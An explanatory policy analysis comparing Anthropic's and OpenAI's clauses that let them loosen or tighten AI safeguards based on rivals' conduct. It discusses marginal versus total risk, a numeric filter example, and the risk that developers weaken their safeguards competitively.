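Anthropic and OpenAI have written clauses that let them adjust their safeguards in response to other developers. The clauses depend on a distinction between the total risk in the world and the marginal risk, which is the part one developer adds. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, a second such model may add little to the total.

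| Policy | What triggers the clause | What the developer may or must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards; would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
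| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | May lower its requirements if this adds no meaningful risk; must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Rivals adopt stronger safeguards, or Anthropic has a clear lead | Expects to strengthen its own |

Anthropic's clause has become broader over time. In 2023, carelessness by an ordinary competitor would not have been enough to trigger it. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not keep up. Under the 2026 policy, it starts with weaker safeguards for future models and raises them if others raise theirs. Both arrangements could lead to the same safeguards, but Anthropic previously had to justify doing less, whereas now others usually have to act first.

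A developer can invoke such a clause whether or not its safeguard works. Suppose that 100 people try to get help with a weapon from one developer's model, and its filter stops 90 of them. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no filter. If all 90 switch to the rival's model, all 100 get help, and removing the first developer's filter would not change the total. Yet the filter still stops 90% of the people who try to get past it, and a red team testing it would get the same results as before the rival's release.

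In practice, some of those people would not switch, perhaps because they don't know about the other model or lack the skill to run it. If only 60% of the 90 switched, 54 would get help elsewhere and 36 would give up, so the filter would still prevent 36 successes out of 100. A developer that invokes the clause is therefore making a claim about how attackers behave, and should support it with evidence that tests of the filter can't provide.

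These clauses can also let one developer's weak safeguards lead others to weaken theirs. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival it cites. But if several developers had the same clause, each could weaken its safeguards to just above the level of the least careful one, as long as it could argue that its own change added little risk. The total risk could still rise a lot. OpenAI's requirement to acknowledge the change publicly would at least make this visible.

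However, rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions without any such announcement. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient for a release. A careless rival could therefore make a weaker set of safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause. To rule this out, OpenAI could state in each public summary of a Safeguards Report whether it would have reached the same conclusion if no rival had released a comparable model.

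A safeguard that a developer lowers because of a rival's conduct is better described as suspended than retired. If the rival adds a filter or withdraws its model, the original reason for the safeguard applies again. The developer should therefore keep the safeguard in working order and say in advance which changes by the rival would lead it to restore the safeguard.
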